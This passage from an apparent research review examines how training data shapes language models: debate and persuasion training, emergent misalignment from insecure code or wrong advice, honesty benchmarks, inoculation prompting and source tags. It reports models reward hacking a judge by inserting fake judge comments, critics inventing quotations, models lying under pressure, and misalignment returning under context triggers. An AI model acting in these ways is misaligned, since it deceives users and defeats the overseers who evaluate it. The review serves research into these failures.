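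TruthfulQA scores rose too, but plain rephrasing raised them more than debate did, so the debate format can't be the reason. When the researchers pretrained a model with 8 billion weights from scratch, conversations between two students raised its GSM8K score from 4.8% to 10.8%, but its TruthfulQA score only from 35.9% to 37.8%. They did not pretrain a model from scratch with the debate style.

Unlike in classroom debates, neither speaker had to defend something false, because the instructions told the Llama model to stay faithful to the page and add no outside information or personal opinions. TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, not the claims in the conversations, so nobody measured which side's claims the model treated as true after training.

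Dialogue may also help because it is rare on the web. *BeyondWeb* (2025) estimates that conversations make up less than 2.7% of web text, and finds that raising their share in pretraining improved performance. It counted interview-like transcripts, customer support, FAQs and question forums as conversations, so this result is better evidence for dialogue in general than for debate.

### Predicting a debater and winning a debate

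A model trained only on the text of debates learns how often debaters use each argument, regardless of which arguments win. If 70% of the speeches for a motion use a sound argument and 30% use a misleading one, the speeches the model generates for that motion will tend to use them in about the same proportions.

A reward for winning changes those shares. Suppose that the sound argument wins 50% of the time and the misleading one 60%. A developer lets the model write many speeches, keeps only the winners, and trains the model to predict those. With $q_m$ and $q_s$ for the shares of misleading and sound speeches, and $w_m$ and $w_s$ for how often each wins, one round gives

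$$\frac{q_m'}{q_s'} = \frac{q_m}{q_s} \times \frac{w_m}{w_s}$$

The misleading argument's share rises from 30% to 34% after one round and to about 73% after ten, although the model has read no new text. The same procedure would favour the sound argument if it won more often, so what the model learns depends on whether the audience can tell the two apart.

### Winning without an opponent's reply

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a procedure much like one round of this. They had two models, each with 8 billion weights, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated audience members chose between them. The researchers then finetuned the model on the winning message with LoRA. In a second version (shown in the table), the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.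 GPT-4o then checked the messages for misleading claims.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

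Misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the prompts told the models to be truthful. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen on social media. On the same task, Llama became less misleading while winning more often. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful. So greater success did not always come with more misleading claims. A comparison with models finetuned on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from the audience's choices.

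Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict between persuasion and accuracy in a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the UK, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most persuasive prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence, so a model can argue from information and still be inaccurate.

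The same study suggests that imitating successful persuaders increases a model's persuasiveness less than optimising for persuasion does. Finetuning Llama models with 8 and 405 billion weights on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect on their persuasiveness. Generating at least 12 replies at each turn and sending the one a second model rated most persuasive shifted people's opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points. That method doesn't change the weights of the model that writes the replies, so it shows what selection for persuasion favours but not what a model would learn from it.

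### Winning against an opponent

An opponent can make misleading arguments less rewarding. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to argue for an assigned answer to a question about a short story. One debater had the right answer and the other had a plausible wrong one. The judge, a finetuned GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

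After the debaters were trained, the judge picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often. When the researchers trained a model to persuade the judge with no opponent, it won more often, but the judge became no more accurate. The debaters learned to quote 96% more of the story. The model trained without an opponent repeated itself more and quoted about 70% less, though the drop in quoting was barely significant.

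Rebuttal seems to have helped the judge little. The judge was right 68% of the time with one speaker, 75% with two speakers who argued for different answers without seeing each other's arguments, and 77% with a debate. Most of the improvement came from seeing the evidence for both sides, which a reader also gets from a pair of opposing briefs.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on competition maths. A Gemini model learned to write solutions that a weaker Gemini model, the judge, would accept as correct. Without an opponent, it soon learned to exploit the judge, for instance by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy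 then peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

The critic, in effect, had an assigned side. One version of its prompt told it to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and argued over the wording of problems instead. Similarly, a solver told to give wrong answers learned from the reward to give right ones despite its instructions. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length.

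*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) involved no training, but found that debate on coding and logic problems helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in a more complicated debate game, and the models ended up exploiting their opponent's weaknesses or saying nothing informative. Guan and Hou blame both the training method and the models' size, but the models had only 1 billion weights and may simply have been too weak to play.

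### Do opposing sides cancel out?

If a corpus contains equally good briefs for and against a sugar tax, training on both doesn't push a model toward either side when someone asks a neutral question. Each brief also supplies evidence that the other leaves out. Feng and colleagues found that pooling the predictions of their left-leaning and right-leaning models raised balanced accuracy in detecting misinformation to 90.9%, from 88.6% for the best single model. But they combined the outputs of separate models, which is different from training one model on both sides.

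Real corpora may not be balanced in this way. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified documents from the training data of open models as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that the 2025 study found a majority of left-leaning data. Classroom debates should be more balanced, since teachers usually assign both sides, but they are probably a tiny part of any corpus.

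Even a perfect balance of the two sides would cancel only their differences, so a model could still learn the habits they share, such as sounding certain and leaving out inconvenient evidence. The economics experiment is weak evidence of this. On leading questions that invite hard-left views, the original model's answers scored 0.11 for extremeness, compared with 0.37 for the model trained on left-leaning answers and 0.31 for the one trained on right-leaning answers. Each slant raised the score even on questions from the opposite side of politics. Training on both might therefore leave a model with moderate opinions on average but make it more likely to say extreme things.

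The opposite worry is that debates teach a model to argue fluently for anything. Chat models can already do this to some extent. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded the views of four models on 145 moral and controversial questions, then prompted them to debate. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own view, but another model rated the arguments they made against their own view as better written. When told that the judge disagreed with them, they tended to choose the judge's side.

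A model isn't being dishonest just by arguing fluently when a user has asked for the argument. The danger is that it might argue the same way when the user wants a straight answer. The maths debates are somewhat reassuring because the same weights played both roles, and the solutions stayed accurate while the criticism became unfair. However, the prompts made the two roles clear, and the solver was also rewarded for convincing the judge.

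Several predictions remain untested. If briefs for opposing sides cancel out in the opinions they teach but not in their one-sided style, a model pretrained on a balanced set should hold the same opinions as one that never read them, but state them with more confidence and fewer counterarguments. If models mainly infer what sort of person is speaking, an argument should shift a model's opinions less when it carries a note that a teacher assigned the side than when it is presented as a sincere column. If rewarding a model for winning debates does more harm than having it read them, a model trained to win should answer ordinary questions less accurately than one that has only read the transcripts.

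## Can wrong teaching text make a model dishonest?

Finetuning on wrong answers can make a model dishonest, and sometimes malicious, when the training text presents those answers as sincere help. If the text shows that someone asked for the error, as a teacher might, most of the effect disappears from ordinary tests, but it can return when a later prompt resembles the training text. The evidence comes from finetuning, mostly of chat models. No published experiment appears to have tested whether wrong teaching text has this effect in pretraining.

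### Repeating a falsehood and telling a lie

A model that has learned 2/5 as the right answer writes the same thing as one that is lying about it, so a test of honesty has to measure separately what the model believes. The MASK benchmark compares what a model says under pressure with its replies to neutral questions. Each item concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. If the replies disagree, they record the model as having no belief, so it can't have lied. Evasive answers don't count as lies either. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six forms of pressure, which include requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, to supply invented statistics, and to stand by an earlier false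 statement.

Ten well-known models lied on between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of items. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. The method was fairly reliable. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement was true, its reply matched the benchmark's result in 84% of cases.

Smith and colleagues doubt that such items always show an intention to deceive. Some items give the model a character with a reason to mislead, and a model that plays along may only be following instructions. They also distinguish deception by reflex, as when an opossum plays dead, from strategic deception, as when a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A model finetuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. Most of the finetuned models in this section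 could be too, so the experiments are better evidence that models assert what they represent as false than that they intend to deceive.

### Flawed code, with and without a class

In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. In conversations unrelated to code, the finetuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48.

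Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment. The second is the closest existing test of whether a teaching purpose protects a model, because the model still learned to write the same insecure code.

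*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the original study, shows that the protection is incomplete. The researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on the same datasets. The GPT-4.1 models trained on the classroom version gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts. The researchers then put the same questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class. The message stated that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. With these prompts, an average of 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Asked about gender roles, for example, one model answered that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, which gave 0.3% misaligned answers to the classroom prompts.

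Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, also found that a short prompt about teaching a cybersecurity class brought back some misalignment. The models trained on the classroom version still wrote insecure code about as often as the others, so the stated purpose had only kept the training from affecting their behavior on other subjects. The effect of the teaching prompt matters more for a tutoring product than elsewhere, since teachers preparing materials are among its normal users.

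The results are less clear for open models. Nadaf finetuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on both versions of the insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on the original version and 4.5 to 8.0% of the time after the classroom version, so the classroom request gave no visible protection. A more sensitive measure showed that, as expected, the first training step on the original version pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the first step on the classroom version.

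Many open models hardly show the basic effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finetuned 12 of them on the insecure code, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3 (235 billion) became misaligned in both training runs. When insecure code does so little damage to a model, we can't learn much by comparing its effects with those of the classroom version.

### Wrong advice and wrong sums

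Wrong advice has a stronger and more reliable effect than insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, maths and science. For each question it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after finetuning on the wrong answers in any subject, but not after finetuning on the correct ones. A version trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

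Small models are vulnerable too. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), finetuning OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights, on wrong advice about cars, careers or education raised its share of misaligned answers from under 5% to over 40%.

These studies measure malice more than honesty. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested honesty directly. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct or wrong answers, then ran parts of MASK. On items that give the model a fact and a reason to misreport it, the honesty score was 34.3 after training on wrong maths and 56.9 after correct maths. For medicine, the scores were 38.0 and 55.1. The relevant facts were in the prompt, so false beliefs picked up in training can't easily explain the drop. On requests for disinformation, the model trained on wrong maths did no worse.

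Hu and colleagues' second test compares a model's written reasoning with its final answer. The table shows how often the answer contradicted the reasoning in a deceptive way. The rate was 26.9% before any finetuning.

| Subject of the training answers | Correct | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Maths | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

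Every wrong dataset led to more deception than the correct one in the same subject, but the increase for subtly wrong maths was negligible. Only four of the six wrong datasets clearly raised the deception rate above its level before finetuning.

#### How much wrong data it takes

Estimates of how much wrong text is needed range from 1% to 75% of the training set, depending on the subject and the measure. Wang and colleagues kept the set at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was wrong. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, while the threshold for code was 75%. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) found that accuracy and safety dropped sharply when 10% of the data was wrong.

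The lowest figure, 1%, comes from Hu and colleagues, who mixed wrong medical answers into ordinary instruction data. At that level, the honesty score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell by a quarter and Llama's fell by 8%. In their second test, however, Llama was less deceptive with 5% wrong answers (21.1%) than with none (25.7%). The results therefore vary a good deal for reasons unrelated to the wrong data, so the effects of such small amounts are uncertain.

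#### Obvious or subtle errors

The studies differ on whether subtle or obvious errors do more harm. Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment after subtly wrong advice than after obviously wrong advice, and *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* also reports that subtle errors were worse. *Knowingly Wrong* found that obvious errors did much more harm.

In that study, researchers sorted wrong answers to maths, trivia, cooking and sports questions into five levels of wrongness. For a maths problem whose answer is 108, a mildly wrong solution gives 110, while a badly wrong one uses 10% instead of 90% and "double" instead of "half", and gives 240. Qwen3.6, with 27 billion weights, gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time after training on the mildest maths errors and over 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the less the model had believed the training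 answers beforehand, the more misaligned it became.

After this training, the model wrote wrong answers to new questions in the same subject. When it had to choose between a right and a wrong option, it still gave the right one a higher probability. That looks like dishonesty as MASK defines it, except for the intention that the definition requires. The evidence from the model's activations is less clear, because a classifier trained to detect truth in them had more trouble telling the wrong answers from the right ones than before the training.

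Wrongness and disbelief rose together in this experiment, so either could have caused the damage. In a second experiment, the researchers made two sets of training answers about each of 12 recent news events, both asserting the same false outcome. They produced one set by instructing a model to assert the outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave the model a detailed account of a world in which the outcome had happened. They removed the instructions and the account before finetuning. For 11 of the 12 events, the second set caused less misalignment, and the model trained on it usually came to represent the false outcome as true.

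If this result holds more widely, text that convinces a model of a falsehood makes it less accurate but leaves its honesty mostly intact, while text that trains it to assert what it disbelieves puts its honesty at risk. A model that ignores a warning and concludes that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres would be mistaken, but not dishonest in saying so. However, the two sets of answers also differed in wording, which could explain some of the result. The study also used only LoRA training on questions and answers, so nobody knows whether training on documents has the same effect.

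The studies may disagree about subtle errors partly because they define them differently. Wang and colleagues' subtly wrong health advice is detailed, plausible and dangerous, and GPT-4o wrote it on request, so the model could presumably recognise the advice as wrong. The mildest maths errors in *Knowingly Wrong* are slips anyone might make. Wang and colleagues also excluded satirical answers as incoherent. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of these answers, so excluding them may have made obvious errors look less harmful. A planted slip in a maths worksheet is much more like answering 110 instead of 108 than like giving bad medical advice.

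### Wrong answers as evidence about the speaker

Finetuning a model on wrong car advice can lead it to recommend robbing a bank. One explanation is that a model treats its training text as evidence about who is speaking. Someone who calmly gives harmful advice is probably careless, joking or malicious, and a malicious person would also behave badly on other subjects. Finetuning raises the probability of the malicious character as a whole because this helps the model predict the wrong answers.

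This extends the mixture of sources that explained why a wrong answer can stay with the exercises. Suppose that one helper in a thousand is malicious. A malicious helper hides a flaw in 90% of programs, and an ordinary one leaves such a flaw in 1%. After $n$ flawed programs that nobody asked for, the odds that the helper is malicious are

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999}\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.01}\right)^{n}$$

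which gives a probability of 8% after one program and 89% after two. If the user asked for flawed code for a class, both kinds of helper would supply it 90% of the time. The ratio in brackets becomes 1, and the probability stays at 0.1% however many programs the model reads. The classroom request removes the evidence of malice without changing the code.

The same reasoning applies to a planted slip. Ordinary people often make slips, so a solution that ends in 110 is weak evidence of its writer's character. An absurd solution is much harder to explain as an honest attempt.

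Joshi and colleagues proposed that models group speakers who share features into "personas". The effects of finetuning on TruthfulQA spread to unrelated questions, which supported this idea. Wang and colleagues later looked for such personas inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after finetuning on wrong answers.

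The most influential feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice and one for descriptions of "what not to do". Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction more strongly, which is consistent with their processing the advice as a joke.

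Nadaf looked for the persona before any bad finetuning. He ran the same response through the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description. The differences in four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, overlapped about 650 times more than random directions would.

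Nadaf then removed this shared part from the activations throughout a finetuning run on bad examples. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared part to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers without any finetuning. The drop to zero is weaker evidence than the other result, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training examples. Removing the shared part may have prevented misalignment simply by blocking most of what the model could learn from the dataset.

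The persona account also predicts that a text can cause problems without being false or harmful, and this seems right. Tan and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on harmless but odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. Finetuning on popular tastes had no such effect. This resembles the shift to the political right that followed training on a preference for country music. A model can therefore be badly mistaken in what it infers about a speaker, and a teacher's text might mislead it in the same way.

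### Asking for the bad behaviour in training

If the trouble comes from unexplained bad behaviour, a developer can explain the behaviour. In inoculation prompting, the developer requests the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and leaves that request out when people use the model. The classroom request for insecure code worked in much the same way, except that its wording varied between examples.

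Tan and colleagues demonstrated the method with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary finetuning on these answers taught a model both habits. Adding an instruction to every training example changed which habit became the default. When the instruction was to speak Spanish, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model later answered in English in capitals 35% or 75% of the time, depending on the test prompt, and almost never in ordinary Spanish. When the training instruction was to use capitals instead, the model later answered in ordinary Spanish at least 96% of the time.

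The same method nearly eliminated emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example in three datasets, including the insecure code. The finetuned models still learned the narrow habit each dataset taught, but they rarely misbehaved elsewhere. A similar-looking prompt that did not mention the flaws did not reduce the misalignment.

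Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea on four other problems, one of which is close to tutoring. They finetuned a 2-billion-weight Gemma model on conversations in which a user proposes an answer to a maths problem and the model confirms it. Because the users in the training set were always right, the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Prompts stating that the user was correct mostly reduced this habit, but the effect depended on the wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

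The protection probably arises because a model has little to learn from an answer it already expects. When a model gives the next token a probability $p$, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. A model might give a wrong answer a probability of 2% without an explanation, but 95% when the prompt asks for a wrong answer. The push would then fall from 0.98 to 0.05, about a twentieth of its original strength. This would also explain why warnings on factual documents do so little, since calling a document false doesn't lead the model to expect its particular false claims.

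Wichers and colleagues found that, across four settings, prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected the model better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But in a fifth case, with a base model that did not yet follow instructions, none of the prompts drew out the behaviour before training, yet some still protected the model.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites other work reporting that part of the benefit may also come from using any fixed prompt in training and dropping it later. That can't explain all of the benefit, because unrelated prompts did badly in both of the 2025 studies. The paper also notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and that inoculation gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

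### When a similar context returns

A model protected in this way has often learned to misbehave in a particular context. Dubiński and colleagues tested several protections, first with ordinary prompts and then with prompts that resembled or repeated part of the training text. The table shows the share of misaligned answers. The wrong trivia answers are deliberate errors stated confidently, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in another city.

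| Protection | Model and bad data | Ordinary prompts | Prompts like the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users ask for flaws for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1, insecure code | near zero | 7.1% |
| Four good chats for each flawed program | GPT-4.1, insecure code | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 good chats afterwards | GPT-4o, insecure code | near zero | 0.4% |
| Inoculation prompt | GPT-4.1, another model's wrong trivia answers | little or none | about 22% |
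| Inoculation prompt | GPT-4.1, its own wrong trivia answers | little or none | about 12% |

The trivia experiment is the closest of these to deliberately wrong teaching text. Its inoculation prompt asked for obviously incorrect answers to trivia questions and truthful, helpful replies to everything else. With this prompt, the finetuned models still gave misaligned answers to other questions. Training on the model's own wrong answers did less harm than training on another model's, possibly because the model was already more likely to produce them. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the harm.

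The context doesn't have to match the training context exactly to trigger misbehavior. For the insecure code in the second and third rows, an instruction to format the answer as Python text was enough. GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" sentence misbehaved when a prompt told them to be "maximally truth-seeking", though that prompt didn't make the original model misbehave.

An instruction with the opposite meaning can also bring the behaviour back. In another experiment, the researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, alongside 3,000 ordinary examples. When test questions shared the unusual format of those 90, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. An inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character in role-play reduced that rate to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. Putting the prompt back raised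 the rate to nearly 100%, and a prompt telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also produced many such answers.

These results suggest that in teaching material, the phrase "Find the mistake" may act as both a label and a trigger. A model could learn to keep planted errors out of ordinary conversation but still behave strangely when a teacher asks it to check a worksheet. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would miss this. However, the rates in the table come from models finetuned briefly on thousands of bad examples, and a few worksheets in a large corpus should have a much weaker effect.

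### From finetuning to pretraining

Several features of finetuning probably exaggerate the danger. The most important is that the wrong answers in all of these experiments are the assistant's own replies, so they are direct evidence about the character users will later meet. A wrong solution in a textbook is evidence about the textbook's author, or about the imaginary pupil who wrote it. A pretrained model also has no fixed assistant character yet, and has read the work of millions of other writers.

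The share of bad examples is also much higher than in a real corpus. Even the lowest estimate, 1%, is for a small finetuning set used at the end of training, when each example can change the model more. Wrong school maths seems to be one of the milder kinds of bad data, at least when the errors look like honest mistakes.

There is some evidence that later training can repair the damage. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had misaligned with insecure code and finetuned it on 120 examples of secure code, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Developers finetune a pretrained model on far more than 120 good examples before releasing it. But the GPT-4o model in the table still misbehaved occasionally in coding contexts after 10,000 good chats, so the repair may be incomplete in contexts that resemble the original bad text.

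Pretraining could also contribute less directly. The features that Wang and colleagues found respond to passages in pretraining text, which suggests that models first learn these characters there. Sarcastic guides to what not to do are one kind of deliberately wrong text. A corpus with more of them might give a model a clearer idea of a speaker who gives bad advice, which later finetuning could bring out. But the same texts might help the model recognise such a speaker and keep that character separate from its own. Nadaf's results can't show which of these happens, because he studied a model that had already gone through chat training.

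Results from base models, which have had no chat training, add little. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* included base models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families, and each became misaligned in only one of two runs on the insecure code. The DeepSeek chat model became misaligned in both runs and the Qwen chat model of the same size in neither, so chat training made no consistent difference.

To test this directly, researchers could pretrain two models on corpora that differ only in whether they include worksheets with deliberate errors, give both the same chat training, and measure their honesty with MASK. Since the bad behaviour can depend on context, they would also have to include prompts that look like worksheets. If the persona account is right, worksheets that show why the error is there should do less harm than the same errors presented as sincere answers.

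## Can source tags teach a model which text to trust?

In small finetuning experiments, a source tag made a model learn slightly more from one kind of text than from another if earlier training had shown which tag was reliable. In pretraining, tags have made models less toxic, easier to steer and quicker to train, but no published pretraining experiment appears to have tested whether tags make a model believe fewer planted errors. Another risk is that a model can learn to follow the tag and neglect the text.

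### Two random strings

The main evidence comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They finetuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced many of the names with random aliases such as "xyz", and supplied short definitions that linked an alias to a name. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings with no prior meaning. Call them "qwerty" and "zvbnty". The experiment ran as follows:

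1. In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and on questions with answers, all as separate documents. After "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", the answers about xyz fitted Cleopatra, for instance that xyz was a queen. After "zvbnty abc Socrates", the answers about abc did not fit Socrates, for instance that abc lived in the UK.
2. In the second stage, the model trained only on new definitions, such as "qwerty bgn Darwin" and "zvbnty qwe Curie". Nothing in this stage showed whether they were true.
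3. The researchers then asked the model about bgn and qwe.

The model was more likely to answer as if bgn were Darwin than as if qwe were Curie. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how much the model learned in the second, though nobody had designed the training to do that. They describe the difference as small but significant across 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases. The training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict both about equally well, but it used one kind more than the other when answering questions.

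The difference was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. But on that test, the model seems to have done better with definitions carrying a third tag it had never seen than with those carrying the reliable tag. The first stage may have taught the model to discount the unreliable tag without giving it any extra trust in the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result, and the model did better with the reliable tag than with the third one when they trained it on everything in a single stage.

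The tags affected learning even when they were sometimes wrong. The model ignored tags that were right about half the time, but as the tags became more reliable, the gap widened between how much it learned from definitions with the good tag and from those with the bad one. At 95% reliability, it learned more from false definitions with the good tag than from true definitions with the bad one, even though it had trained on questions that showed which definitions were true. A model can therefore learn an occasional falsehood from a usually reliable source despite contrary evidence. If 95% of a textbook's statements are true, a tag that only identifies the textbook might likewise make its few planted errors more believable.

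The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion weights, and the researchers reproduced it in other models, including the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. On most tests it appeared only when the name came last in the definition, as one would expect, since models have difficulty reversing facts.

In a side experiment, the researchers skipped the first stage and used "is" and "isn't" as the two tags. Questions that asked for names showed that the model had learned more from the "is" definitions, but questions about attributes, such as a person's country, did not. A plain denial therefore had a limited effect even without the first stage.

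### How a tag can change learning

A tag could work in two ways. The model might retrieve the tag when it answers a question and use it to determine whether to rely on the definition. Or the tag might change what the model learns from the definition during training.

The second possibility is easier to see with a little calculus. Let $g_d$ be the gradient of the loss on a definition and $g_q$ the gradient of the loss on a related question with its right answer. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the definition moves the weights by $-\eta g_d$, which changes the loss on the question by about

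$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\; g_d \cdot g_q$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also makes the matching answer more probable. If they are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without changing its answers.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this agreement between gradients in a model that had been through only the first stage, using definitions it had not yet trained on. The agreement was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict which tag had introduced an alias from the model's activations while it answered a question. The classifier failed with the standard word order, which is evidence against the idea that the model recalls the tag when it answers.

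It is still unclear why the gradients come to align. One theory is that the noise from training on small batches causes it. Larger batches did weaken the effect, but they also made the model worse at the whole task.

If this account is right, a learned tag avoids the main weakness of a written warning. In the warning experiments, nothing in training rewarded connecting the warning to the claim. In the two-tag experiment, believing definitions with the unreliable tag led to wrong predictions on the questions, which raised the loss, so training pushed the model to treat the tags differently. The tags also covered many unrelated people, so a rule about the tag was more widely useful than a fact about one person, such as Socrates.

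### Why respected institutions made no difference

A model should already have learned from pretraining that some sources are more reliable than others, so Slocum and colleagues tested whether citing reputable sources makes a false claim easier to train into a model. They had Claude revise their synthetic documents in several ways before finetuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on them. One version attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third to nobody in particular. The model's measured belief in the claims was the same for all three versions.

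Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief in the claim somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain. Agreement among the documents and direct statements of the claim mattered much more.

This result is compatible with the two-tag experiment. In each of Slocum and colleagues' training runs, all the documents about a claim agreed and had the same kind of source, whereas Li and colleagues found the preference for newspapers over novels when two versions of a fact conflicted. The effect of the random tags was also small, and 40,000 documents in agreement could easily outweigh it.

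Slocum and colleagues also put the same tag before every synthetic document and mixed in ordinary web pages without it. Together, these steps kept the finetuned model from bringing up the planted claim in unrelated conversations, but the model still asserted the claim when someone asked about the subject without the tag. A tag can therefore teach a model when a topic is relevant without affecting whether the model believes what it has read.

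### Good and bad tokens

In conditional pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a tag that describes it, and the developer later supplies the tag for the kind of text they want. The fraction error shows why this could help. In the earlier example without headings, one such error in the text raised the probability of 2/5 on the next sum to 33%. If every training text had carried an accurate tag $k$ for its kind, the model could predict

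$$P(w \mid c, k)$$

directly, with no need to guess the source from the context $c$. With the tag for ordinary text, the probability of 2/5 would stay at 1% whatever errors came before. With the tag for exercises, it would be 60%.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested the idea on models with 124 million weights, each pretrained from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it based on the rating. When generating text, the model started from the "good" token. Its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining. The method also reduced leaks of personal information and violations of a Python style guide, and the models did about as well as ordinary ones on other tasks.

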